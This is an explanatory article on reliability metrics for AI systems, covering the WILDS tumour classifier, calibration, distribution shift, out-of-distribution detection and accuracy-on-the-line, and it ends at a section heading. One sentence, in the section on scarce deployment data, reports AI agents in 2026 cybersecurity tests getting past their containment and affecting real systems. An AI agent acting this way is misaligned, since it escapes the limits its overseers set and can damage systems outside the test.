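# Choosing reliability metrics for AI systems when real-world testing is limited

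## What reliability means and what limited testing leaves unknown

An AI system is reliable when it performs as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers, buyers and regulators often have to judge reliability before the system has had much real use, so they rely on metrics. Each metric is a number that comes from a fixed procedure and represents one aspect of reliability, such as the share of correct answers or how far that share falls when the inputs change. In an article for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, researchers at Stanford University ask which laboratory metrics would justify confidence in a model's performance in practice, and whether good results on those metrics imply good results on others that nobody has measured.

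### What a reliability claim contains

The Stanford researchers started with definitions of reliability and robustness from the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes both definitions from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. Reliability is an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", and robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A reliability claim therefore covers only the stated conditions. NIST extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated, which no test plan can list in advance.

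These definitions alone are not enough to run a test. The CSET researchers ask what it means to "perform as required", and which circumstances belong in the "variety". For software that classifies microscope images of tissue by whether they contain a tumour, "as required" might mean that it misses almost no cancers, or that it raises few enough false alarms for pathologists to keep heeding them. A product can meet one requirement and fail the other. The circumstances might include another brand of scanner, a rare cancer, or a person who tampers with the images. The time interval also needs a unit. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests counting calls to an algorithm, or miles for a self-driving car, when calendar time is a poor measure of how much work the system has done.

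NIST deliberately leaves these choices to the user. Its framework calls for human judgment in picking metrics and thresholds. The draft *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) explains that requirements and evaluation methods differ so much between applications that organisations need assessments fitted to their own objectives. This is sensible, but it means that two vendors can both call a product reliable and mean different things. Anyone who writes the word into a law or a technical standard has to make the same choices.

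In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a failure definition, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The failure definition covers both wrong results and unacceptable ways of reaching right ones, such as a breach of privacy or an action that nobody authorised. The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the claim holds, including any attacks the system should withstand. The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it counts only as long as the operating conditions stay materially the same. For the tumour classifier, such a claim might read: "Over the next 10,000 slides from these two scanner models and this staining protocol, the software will miss fewer than 1 in 200 of the tumours that a panel of pathologists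 finds. Here are the test results." Unlike "highly reliable", this claim is specific enough for a buyer to dispute each part.

Pan and colleagues study self-driving cars in California, where companies that test on public roads must report each disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. In this case, a failure is a disengagement rather than a crash, and the operating conditions are California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The evidence is 479 disengagements reported by four companies, together with the miles their cars drove. The counts alone would mislead, because Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per 1,000 miles (0.593 versus 0.083). To get a failure rate, the number of failures must be divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they were counted. The definition of failure also limits what the rate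 can show, because a car that behaves dangerously while nobody takes over produces no disengagement.

### From three hospitals to a fourth

Suppose a company develops its tumour classifier with slides from three hospitals and sells it to a fourth. Machine-learning researchers have studied almost exactly this situation. In such studies, the training data are the examples from which a model learns, and a test set is a collection of examples that developers hold back from training to measure performance. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test material with a scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their systems on the same terms. However, when NIST announced its 2026 draft guidance on benchmarks for language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

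*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark of ten datasets. One contains small image patches from slides of lymph nodes, some with breast cancer that has spread there. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals, a test set of 33,560 other patches from the same slides, and a second test set of 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%. Koh and colleagues trained standard models and found an average accuracy of 93.2% on the three training hospitals and 70.3% on the new one.

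A figure like 93.2% doesn't give the fourth hospital the assurance it wants, for three separate reasons. The rate in a sample may differ from the true rate, the system may perform differently in real use than under test conditions, and the property that was tested may not be the one the hospital cares about.

A test measures the failure rate on a sample of slides, but the buyer wants to know the rate on all future slides. The two can differ by chance alone. A classifier that misses one tumour in 500 has about a 37% chance of missing none in a test of 500 tumour slides (0.998^500 ≈ 0.37). Larger samples reduce this uncertainty, but less so when the cases are not independent. The 33,560 test patches from familiar hospitals come from only 30 slides, and patches from the same slide share a patient, a stain and a scan, so they amount to far fewer than 33,560 independent trials. All 30 slides also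 supplied training data, so the 93.2% does not, strictly speaking, test how the classifier would do on new patients at the same three hospitals.

Even an unlimited number of slides from the original hospitals would not close the gap between test conditions and deployment. The usual cause of this gap is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives later. Koh and colleagues distinguish two forms. In one, the system receives data from a source that was absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. In the other, the sources stay the same but their proportions change, which matters when performance varies between them. One of their models, which classifies land use from satellite images, was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its accuracy for any particular customer depends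 on the mix of regions. Similarly, half of the patches in the tumour test sets contain tumour, but there is no reason to expect the same share in a working laboratory.

The fall of 22.9 percentage points at the new hospital does not measure distribution shift alone. Koh and colleagues warn that this type of comparison does not rule out the possibility that the new hospital's slides are harder to classify. The models had also seen the familiar hospitals' slides before, but not the new hospital's. And the benchmark's makers deliberately chose datasets with large drops. In another dataset they examined, on object recognition by self-driving cars in different places, the shift did little harm. A drop of this size therefore shows what can happen, but is a poor forecast for any given product.

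Hospitals differ in how they process and stain tissue and in the scanners they use, and these differences are visible in the images. If most of the cancer slides in the training data come from one hospital, a model can score well by recognising that hospital. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* with six pathology foundation models, which are large models trained on big collections of tissue images and then adapted to particular tasks. They varied how closely hospital and diagnosis were linked in the training slides, from no link to a perfect one, and kept the test slides free of any link. Accuracy on the test slides fell as the link in the training slides grew stronger. A standard statistical correction for hospital effects worsened the combined score for accuracy and stability in 34 of 48 configurations.

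Newer models still have this problem, though it is shrinking. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) covers ten such models, all of which strongly represented the hospital an image came from. Biological features outweighed the hospital's signature in only one model, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, the mistakes traced back to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison by Kömen and colleagues, in which none of 20 models was fully robust, although those with more training data tended to do better. The most encouraging result comes from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), in which extra training against stain and scanner differences raised a robustness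 index for every model studied, with larger gains for models that started lower.

That index, however, describes whether the images a model internally represents as similar share their biology or their hospital, not what proportion of tumours a product will miss. Results from Carretero and colleagues show how inferring one from the other can go wrong. Of their six models, CONCH and KEEP were the least affected by the hospital on measures of internal representation. The researchers then scored diagnoses on a set of breast cancer slides, averaging accuracy over all strengths of the link between hospital and diagnosis. With one of the two methods for combining patches into a diagnosis for the whole slide, CONCH again came first, at 79%, but KEEP came last, at 55%, barely better than guessing. KEEP still ranked second with that method across all four of the study's datasets, so the internal measures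 were a fair guide to accuracy on average but a poor one for the breast cancer slides.

Strength in one of the more familiar properties also doesn't guarantee strength in another. A classifier can be accurate at the fourth hospital and still give misleading confidence figures. A simple check, described in the CSET article, is that fewer than 1% of the images to which the model assigns less than a 1% chance of tumour should contain one. Accuracy on known tumours doesn't show whether the software would flag an unfamiliar type or confidently misclassify it. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the article, found that five such properties were largely independent of one another across more than 500 models.

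These gaps are separate, so work on one can leave the others unchanged. Testing on ten thousand more slides from the original three hospitals would estimate the failure rate there precisely but provide almost no information about the fourth. Testing on slides from ten more hospitals would help estimate how well the system performs at new sites, but if the company scores only accuracy, it still won't have checked the confidence figures.

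### Why deployment data are scarce

The fourth hospital has to decide whether to buy the system before it can count failures on its own site, which would be the direct remedy. NIST notes that organisations often assess deployed systems this way, through ongoing testing or monitoring. For a new product, there may also be no other customers to ask. A short pilot would catch frequent failures but miss rare ones. If a serious failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 99% chance of containing none.

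When a system's failures can injure people, longer trials put more people at risk. For example, measuring how often a self-driving car overlooks pedestrians on public roads puts those pedestrians in danger. Even tests that developers intend to contain can have effects outside the test environment. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 in which testers had reduced or switched off the ordinary safeguards, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) affected real systems by getting past their containment or using the network access they had.

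Field data from other organizations could fill some of the gap left by limited testing if they shared it. Pan and colleagues write that companies often treat such data as proprietary, and Hong and colleagues attribute the shortage of data on autonomous systems to its sensitivity. California's published driving records are an exception. Public incident databases are a weak substitute. Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 entries in one such database and judged 72 to be reliability failures, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. These entries are good evidence that such failures happen and that some are grave, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody recorded how much the systems had been used in total.

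Finally, the system may change before enough evidence accumulates. Pan and colleagues hold that whenever a developer alters a model, prompt, tool or workflow, somebody has to document the change and retest the affected parts, because results from the previous configuration may no longer apply. The tumour data suggest that this concern is justified. When Koh and colleagues repeatedly trained the same type of model on the same slides, accuracy at the new hospital varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so routine retraining alone could make a product noticeably better or worse there. For systems that keep learning while in use, Corso and colleagues see two options: reassessing the system each time it changes, or obtaining a guarantee about the process by which it changes.

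## Five measures of a classifier's reliability and how weakly they predict one another

Corso and colleagues found that five reliability properties were largely independent, but this finding depends on how they scored each property and compared the models. Image classifiers have changed a good deal since 2023, so the results are partly out of date. But researchers still use the same kinds of score, and several groups have looked for the same relationships in newer models.

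### The five scores

Corso and colleagues designed every score to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better. The simplest, p, is accuracy on a test set from the same distribution as the training images. They estimated p from 1,024 images for each task. Every model got more than 70% right on the tumour slides, so for that task they rescaled p so that 70% became 0 and 100% became 1.

Robustness to distribution shift compares accuracy on shifted data with p. If a model's accuracy on n shifted datasets is p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

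shift robustness = (p₁/p + p₂/p + … + pₙ/p) / n

A score of 1 means that, on average, the model loses no accuracy when the data change. For the tumour classifiers of Koh and colleagues, the ratio at the new hospital is 70.3/93.2, or 0.75. For each task, Corso and colleagues used two real shifts, such as new hospitals or new cameras, and one mild artificial corruption of the images. They averaged over the shifts because accuracy under one shift predicted accuracy under another less well than p did.

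Adversarial robustness is the same kind of ratio, measured on images altered slightly to make the model fail. If q is the accuracy on these images, the score is q/p. Corso and colleagues ran four attack methods on 128 familiar images, and each attack could change any pixel value by at most 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The score therefore covers only those attacks at that strength, and better attack methods or larger changes might lower accuracy further.

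Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, the probability it attaches to its own answer, matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a tumour classifier labels 1,000 slides and its predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 90% are correct. The second holds 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 60% are correct. The classifier's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

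To turn this error into a score, Corso and colleagues computed ECE on the familiar data (E₀) and on each shifted dataset (E₁ to Eₙ), and divided the average by 0.5:

calibration = 1 − (E₀ + E₁ + … + Eₙ) / ((n + 1) × 0.5)

An ECE of 0.07 throughout would give a score of 0.86. The formula uses 0.5 as the maximum ECE because a two-way classifier that is right half the time and always claims certainty has an ECE of 0.5. But ECE can go higher. A species classifier that always claimed certainty and was right 20% of the time would have an ECE of 0.8 and a score of −0.6.

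Binning can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a bin holds 400 slides, half from each of two scanners, and the classifier is 70% confident about each slide. If it is right on 90% of the slides from one scanner and 50% from the other, its accuracy across the bin is 70%, so the bin shows no error. ECE also ignores the direction of errors, so an overconfident model can score the same as an underconfident one.

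An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a familiarity score, and the software flags any image that scores below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more familiar ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures the detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of familiar images that pass against the share of unfamiliar images that pass. The area under it equals the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. If three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

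Corso and colleagues averaged the AUROC of four standard detectors. The choice of detector mattered because, across models, the scores from two of them agreed almost perfectly, while those from another two agreed very little. The unfamiliar images came mostly from other tasks, along with random noise, so a tumour classifier's detector had to tell tissue slides from animal photographs and satellite images. A hospital would care more about whether the detector could recognise an unknown type of tumour, which is probably harder.

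### What the combined score rewards

The holistic reliability score is a weighted average of the five scores. Corso and colleagues say the weights should depend on the application, but in their analyses they gave each score a weight of 0.2. The table shows three invented classifiers scored with these equal weights.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Always answers "tumour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
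| Shift robustness | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Out-of-distribution detection | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Combined score | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Models A and B tie, but they suit different uses. Multiplying each ratio by familiar accuracy gives the accuracy under that condition. Under shift, A is right on 72% of images and B on about 90%, while under attack A is right on 27% and B on about 5%. B is the better choice for a pathology laboratory where nobody has a reason to tamper with the slides. In content moderation, where tampering matters more according to the CSET article, B would be close to useless, and even A would fail on most of the altered images.

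The third classifier ignores the image and always answers "tumour" with 50% confidence. On test sets in which half the images contain tumour, it is right half the time no matter how the data change, so both ratios equal 1. Its calibration is also perfect because its confidence matches its accuracy, so it outscores both useful models. Corso and colleagues stretched the accuracy scale for the tumour slides, which would penalise this classifier, but they did not do so for their other two tasks.

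A model that is right 60% of the time everywhere has a shift robustness of 1, while one that drops from 95% to 85% scores 0.89 despite being far more accurate in both settings. The ratio can even exceed 1. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of 1.04 for CLIP-L/14, a model trained on images paired with text. It did slightly better on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings than on ordinary photographs, where its accuracy was 76%. Reports that give this ratio should also include the raw accuracies.

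Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If adversarial robustness varies by 0.5 between candidate models and out-of-distribution detection by only 0.1, adversarial robustness will largely determine the ranking. To deal with this in their combined score, QUBA, Hesse and colleagues convert each result into standard deviations from the average model before taking the weighted average. They also give each of their three robustness measures a weight of one third, so that robustness does not count three times. ResNet50, one of the most widely used image models, ranked 214th of 326 by this score. A buyer can use QUBA to compare models, but a model can be well above average and still not be good enough for the job.

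### How well the scores predicted one another

Corso and colleagues used three tasks from the WILDS benchmark: recognising 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying satellite images into 62 types of land use, and detecting tumours in tissue patches. They did not use ImageNet, the standard photo dataset in this field, because it was unclear whether progress on it carries over to other tasks. They took 234 models from the WILDS project and trained another 287.

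The models fall into seven groups by training method. Baseline models are trained in the ordinary way. Data augmentation adds edited copies of the training images, and adversarial training adds images that an attack has altered. Ensembles combine the outputs of several models. Fine-tuned models are first trained on a large general dataset, then adapted to the task. The sixth group uses training objectives modified to take account of known subgroups, such as hospitals, and the seventh uses extra images without labels.

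The researchers first subtracted its group's average from each model's score. They then pooled the models and calculated R², the square of the correlation coefficient, for each pair of scores. R² is the share of variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

| Pair of scores | Species | Land use | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and shift robustness | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
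| Accuracy and adversarial robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and out-of-distribution detection | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Shift robustness and adversarial robustness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shift robustness and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Shift robustness and out-of-distribution detection | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial robustness and calibration | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
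| Adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Calibration and out-of-distribution detection | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Twenty-four of the 30 R² values are below 0.2. With an R² of 0.2, using one score to predict the other would shrink the typical error by only about 11%. With the highest value, 0.37, it would shrink by about 21%. Only shift robustness and calibration have a clear positive relationship in all three tasks. Accuracy and adversarial robustness have a weak negative relationship. Corso and colleagues attribute the general pattern to underspecification, which means that training can produce many models that do equally well on one measure and differ on the rest.

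Two features of the method lower these correlations. First, shift robustness is a ratio that divides out the original accuracy, which partly explains its near-zero correlation with accuracy. On the species and land-use tasks, models with higher accuracy on familiar data did tend to have higher accuracy on new data. Second, adversarial robustness is measured on 128 images, so if a model's true accuracy under attack is 30%, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Random error weakens any correlation, so some of the apparent independence of adversarial robustness may be due to noise.

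### What the group averages conceal

Subtracting each group's average removes the part of the correlation that comes from differences between training methods. Suppose baseline models average 0.80 for shift robustness and 0.70 for calibration, fine-tuned models average 0.90 and 0.85, and the two scores are unrelated within each group. Across all the models, those with higher shift robustness tend to be better calibrated, because fine-tuning raises both scores. After the subtraction, both groups average zero on each score and the correlation disappears. A developer who has already chosen a training method can use the adjusted correlation to judge whether picking the best model on one score will help with another. A buyer comparing products from several vendors needs the unadjusted correlation, because the vendors may have used different training methods.

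Some methods did raise several scores together. Averaged over the three tasks, the best ensemble beat the best baseline model by about 0.12 on the combined score. The best fine-tuned models and the best models with ordinary data augmentation each beat that baseline by about 0.08. These figures compare only the best models selected for each method, so a typical model would probably gain less. The ensembles also went through an extra round of selection, since each was the best of 50 random combinations on validation data.

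Corso and colleagues state in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that fine-tuning and ensembling improve all the measures at once. But in their detailed results, ensembling left out-of-distribution detection largely unchanged on the species task, and fine-tuned tumour classifiers were much easier to fool than the baseline models.

The subtraction removes trade-offs as well as shared gains. Adversarial training was the only method that consistently produced high adversarial robustness, but on the species task it always reduced accuracy and shift robustness. This trade-off is mostly a difference between groups, so little of it appears in the adjusted correlations.

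Other methods affected only one measure. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If the raw scores for "tumour" and "healthy" are 2 and 0, the model's confidence in "tumour" is 88%, and dividing by 2 lowers it to 73%. The answer stays the same, so accuracy does too. In the study, temperature scaling nearly always improved calibration without changing the other measures. The training objectives that account for subgroups were meant to raise shift robustness but did not do so consistently.

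Fine-tuned models are worth examining separately because many developers now start from pre-trained models. Within this group, the R² between shift robustness and calibration was 0.57 for species, 0.42 for land use and 0.78 for tumours, far higher than across all groups. Adversarial robustness was still almost unrelated to the other scores, with no R² above 0.13. Good calibration in a fine-tuned model is therefore some evidence of shift robustness, but both scores predict resistance to attack only weakly.

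The paper and the CSET article disagree about data augmentation. According to CSET, it affects robustness to small changes in the data but doesn't clearly improve calibration or the handling of out-of-distribution images. In the paper, the best augmented models improved on nearly every score, and on the species task they improved most in calibration. The difference may come from looking at the best models rather than typical ones, but neither text explains it. The paper is the better source to cite because it shows the scores of individual models. Its own account varies slightly, since in one passage the best augmented species models improve on all measures, while the summary of findings for all three tasks excludes accuracy on familiar data.

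The two texts also emphasize different kinds of pre-training. The CSET article singles out models that learned from images and text together as the best performers. On the paper's species task, hiding parts of an image and training the model to fill them in most dependably produced high shift robustness, though ordinary pre-training on labelled photographs also brought substantial benefits.

Corso and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Their five properties leave out fairness, privacy and interpretability, and they regard safety as a feature of the whole system and its surroundings. A different measure of the same property might have ranked the models differently. They could not try every method or tune each one fully, so a method that failed here might work with other settings. They set no passing scores because acceptable failure rates vary widely. Some aviation requirements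 allow only one failure in a billion hours, while medicine tolerates far more when the alternative is also risky. They also warn that the correlations may apply only to the range of scores in their sample, and that other tasks need their own tests.

### Newer image models

Hesse and colleagues tested 326 ImageNet models on nine properties, including accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration, and balance between classes. Most of the properties improved together. Accuracy even rose with adversarial robustness, the reverse of the weak trend in the 2023 study. Much of the apparent disagreement with Corso and colleagues could arise because Hesse and colleagues did not subtract group averages. Larger training sets, for instance, improved nearly all the properties, and an unadjusted correlation includes the effect of that shared cause.

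Calibration error, however, had a statistically significant correlation with only three of the other properties, and adversarial robustness had none with robustness to image corruption or to new visual styles. With 326 models, a correlation of about 0.11 (an R² of roughly 0.01) is enough for significance, so the nonsignificant correlations must be very weak, at least across this whole collection. Some of the significant ones could be weak too.

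Comparisons of similar models show how large the exceptions can be. One modern training recipe raised the average adversarial robustness ratio from 0.12 to 0.47 but cut the ratio for corrupted images from 0.50 to 0.06. Models trained on both images and text had a ratio of 1.00 for new visual styles, compared with 0.56 for their standard counterparts, but their calibration error was nearly eight times as high. A buyer who relied on the general tendency would have misjudged both kinds of model.

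*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), a smaller study, compared three newer image models with three older ones and found that accuracy and calibration moved in opposite directions. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet photographs and had an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Corso and colleagues' formula, applied to familiar data alone, gives a calibration score of 0.81 for ConvNeXt and 0.92 for the Vision Transformer. The newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied.

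Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it worsened the calibration of the older, overconfident models and improved that of the newer, underconfident ones. On a new collection of ImageNet-style photographs, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. A test on familiar data alone would have ranked ConvNeXt below the Vision Transformer and would not have shown that the gap would narrow or reverse after a shift.

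The same study found that temperature scaling does not always help. On familiar images, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. On the most severely corrupted images, it raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.034 above its uncorrected level, because it had removed underconfidence that would have limited the error. Six models are too few to establish a general rule. On four sets of medical images, calibration depended more on a model's architecture than on its generation, so the ImageNet pattern may not hold in a hospital.

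The evidence on out-of-distribution detection supports the 2023 result more directly. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training method, using eight collections of unfamiliar images. The overall rank correlation between accuracy and detection AUROC, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.04. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (a correlation of 0.38), then declined slightly (−0.08), apparently because some techniques that raise accuracy make familiar and unfamiliar images look more alike inside the model. Earlier researchers had reported a positive link, but they often studied less accurate models or compared different architectures.

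Krumpl and colleagues also found that a detection score depends on the particular pairing of model and detector. The pairing explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the model or the detector did alone, and the type of unfamiliar image explained another 34%. Averaging four detectors, as Corso and colleagues did, gives a fair general impression of a model but may not reflect how well it works with the one detector that a company installs. A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. One of the ResNet-50 models had an average AUROC of 0.89, but a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass also let through 42% of unfamiliar ones.

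Some detectors meant to flag unfamiliar images also flag familiar ones that the model misclassifies. The simplest detector treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. It separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 0.68. A detector called GRAM, which uses patterns from inside the network, scored 0.90 in both cases. But GRAM was no better than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, while the simple detector scored 0.85. A hospital that wants warnings about both unfamiliar slides and likely mistakes would need to test for each.

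Depending on the task, average performance may also be a poor predictor of how much results vary between training runs. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated training from 100 random starting points. Average performance did not correlate significantly with the spread of results in image classification, but in time-series forecasting, better models varied less.

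### Language models

Reliability is measured somewhat differently for language models. One common test is to reword a question and check whether the model still gives the same answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that accuracy and agreement across rewordings had a correlation of −0.51 among smaller models and +0.79 among larger ones. A single correlation across all the models would have hidden this reversal.

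*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that stable answers were not always accurate. Gemma 2 gave the most stable answers across different styles of prompt, with agreement scores of 0.85 to 0.89, but had the lowest accuracy, at 33% to 44%. Llama 3.2 was less stable but the most accurate on most of the question sets. Gemma 2 often repeated the same mistake, so a clinic that tested only for stable answers would have picked the least accurate model.

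*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures strict accuracy, which credits a model only if it answers every version of a question correctly. Strict accuracy generally rose with ordinary accuracy, which is evidence that the two are not fully independent. But it stayed visibly lower even for the most accurate models, so ordinary accuracy overstates how often a user can count on a right answer regardless of wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly finds that the reliability of AI agents has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

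Model size is a poor substitute for testing, at least among smaller models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which covers ten open-weight models and five benchmarks, the correlation between model size and how much accuracy varied with the prompt ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, depending on the benchmark. The study also found a scoring fault that could distort any comparison of this kind. When a prompt asked models to reason step by step but the scoring software read only the first character of the reply, measured accuracy fell by 72–88%. Two separate fixes to the procedure recovered nearly all of the loss, so most of the drop came from the scoring software.

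## When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

Accuracy on familiar data can predict accuracy on new data very well, though it is a weak guide to calibration or resistance to attack. This is the best case for trusting a single narrow metric. A tester can use it to predict a model's accuracy to within about a percentage point after some distribution shifts, but the prediction is almost useless for others.

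### Fitting the line

The main evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from a different distribution. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the points fell close to a straight line for many pairs of datasets.

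| Familiar data | New data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | A later re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A later re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs, pre-trained models | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
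| Animal photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Most models lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10, models stayed on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data when the length of training, the size of the training set or the training settings changed.

The lines are straightest after a change of scale. An accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a gain from 98% to 99% removes half the remaining errors, while a gain from 60% to 61% removes very few. Miller and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The function Φ converts back, so the line gives this prediction:

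new accuracy = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + offset)

Suppose a tester has results for four invented models in both settings.

| Model | Familiar accuracy | New accuracy | Probit, familiar | Probit, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 59% | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 85% | 73% | 1.04 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 90% | 80% | 1.28 | 0.84 |

The least-squares line through the probits has a slope of 0.80 and an offset of −0.20. A fifth model scores 88% on familiar data, which has a probit of 1.175. The line predicts a probit of 0.80 × 1.175 − 0.20 = 0.74 on new data, which converts to an accuracy of 77%. The tester gets this estimate without running the fifth model on new data.

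### Distance from the line

If the fifth model actually scores 82% on the new data, it is 5 percentage points above the line. This difference is its effective robustness, a term from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). It separates gains specific to the new data from those that come with better overall accuracy. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), for example, larger image models lost less accuracy when the images changed. But after the researchers removed the effect of accuracy on familiar data, size had a correlation of −0.36 with accuracy on the changed images in one family of models. The larger models' advantage came from their higher accuracy on familiar data.

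The ratio that Corso and colleagues used for shift robustness doesn't make this separation. On the invented line, a model with 70% familiar accuracy should get 59% on new data, a ratio of 0.84, and a model with 90% should get 80%, a ratio of 0.88. Both models have an effective robustness of zero. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) notes that the two measures rank models identically when their familiar accuracies match, but can disagree otherwise. In that study, later versions of some models improved on new data, but by less than the line predicted, so their effective robustness fell. The study's line was uncertain because the 24 models used to fit it had familiar accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, too narrow a range to determine its slope.

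Miller and colleagues point out that a model can also rise above the line by getting worse. Suppose model 4 chooses between ten classes, and its developer makes it guess at random half the time. It now scores 50% on familiar data and 45% on new data. The line predicts 42% on new data for a model that scores 50% on familiar data, so model 4 now has an effective robustness of 3 points. The 2020 study that introduced the term therefore also uses relative robustness, the change in new-data accuracy that an intervention causes. Here, that change is a loss of 35 points. A useful technique should have positive values for both. Few of the models in that study did, and none had large values for both.

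### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation. In their model, two classes of data form round, bell-shaped clouds of equal spread σ on opposite sides of a classifier's flat boundary. If each cloud's centre lies at distance m from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/σ), so the probit of that accuracy is m/σ.

Suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In high-dimensional data, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary, so this movement has little effect. The new probit is about (α/γ) × (m/σ), so every such classifier falls near the same line, with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy would drop to about 87%.

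This reasoning assumes that the push is unrelated to the boundary. An attacker who knows the model can push straight across the boundary, so the line may not hold. The line also depends on the shape of the clouds. When the researchers added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, meaning the same pattern of variation across pixels, it rose to 0.93. Real photographs are far more complicated than round clouds, so the theory explains how a line can arise, but a buyer can't use it to predict whether a particular shift will produce one.

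### Models that tie on the test set

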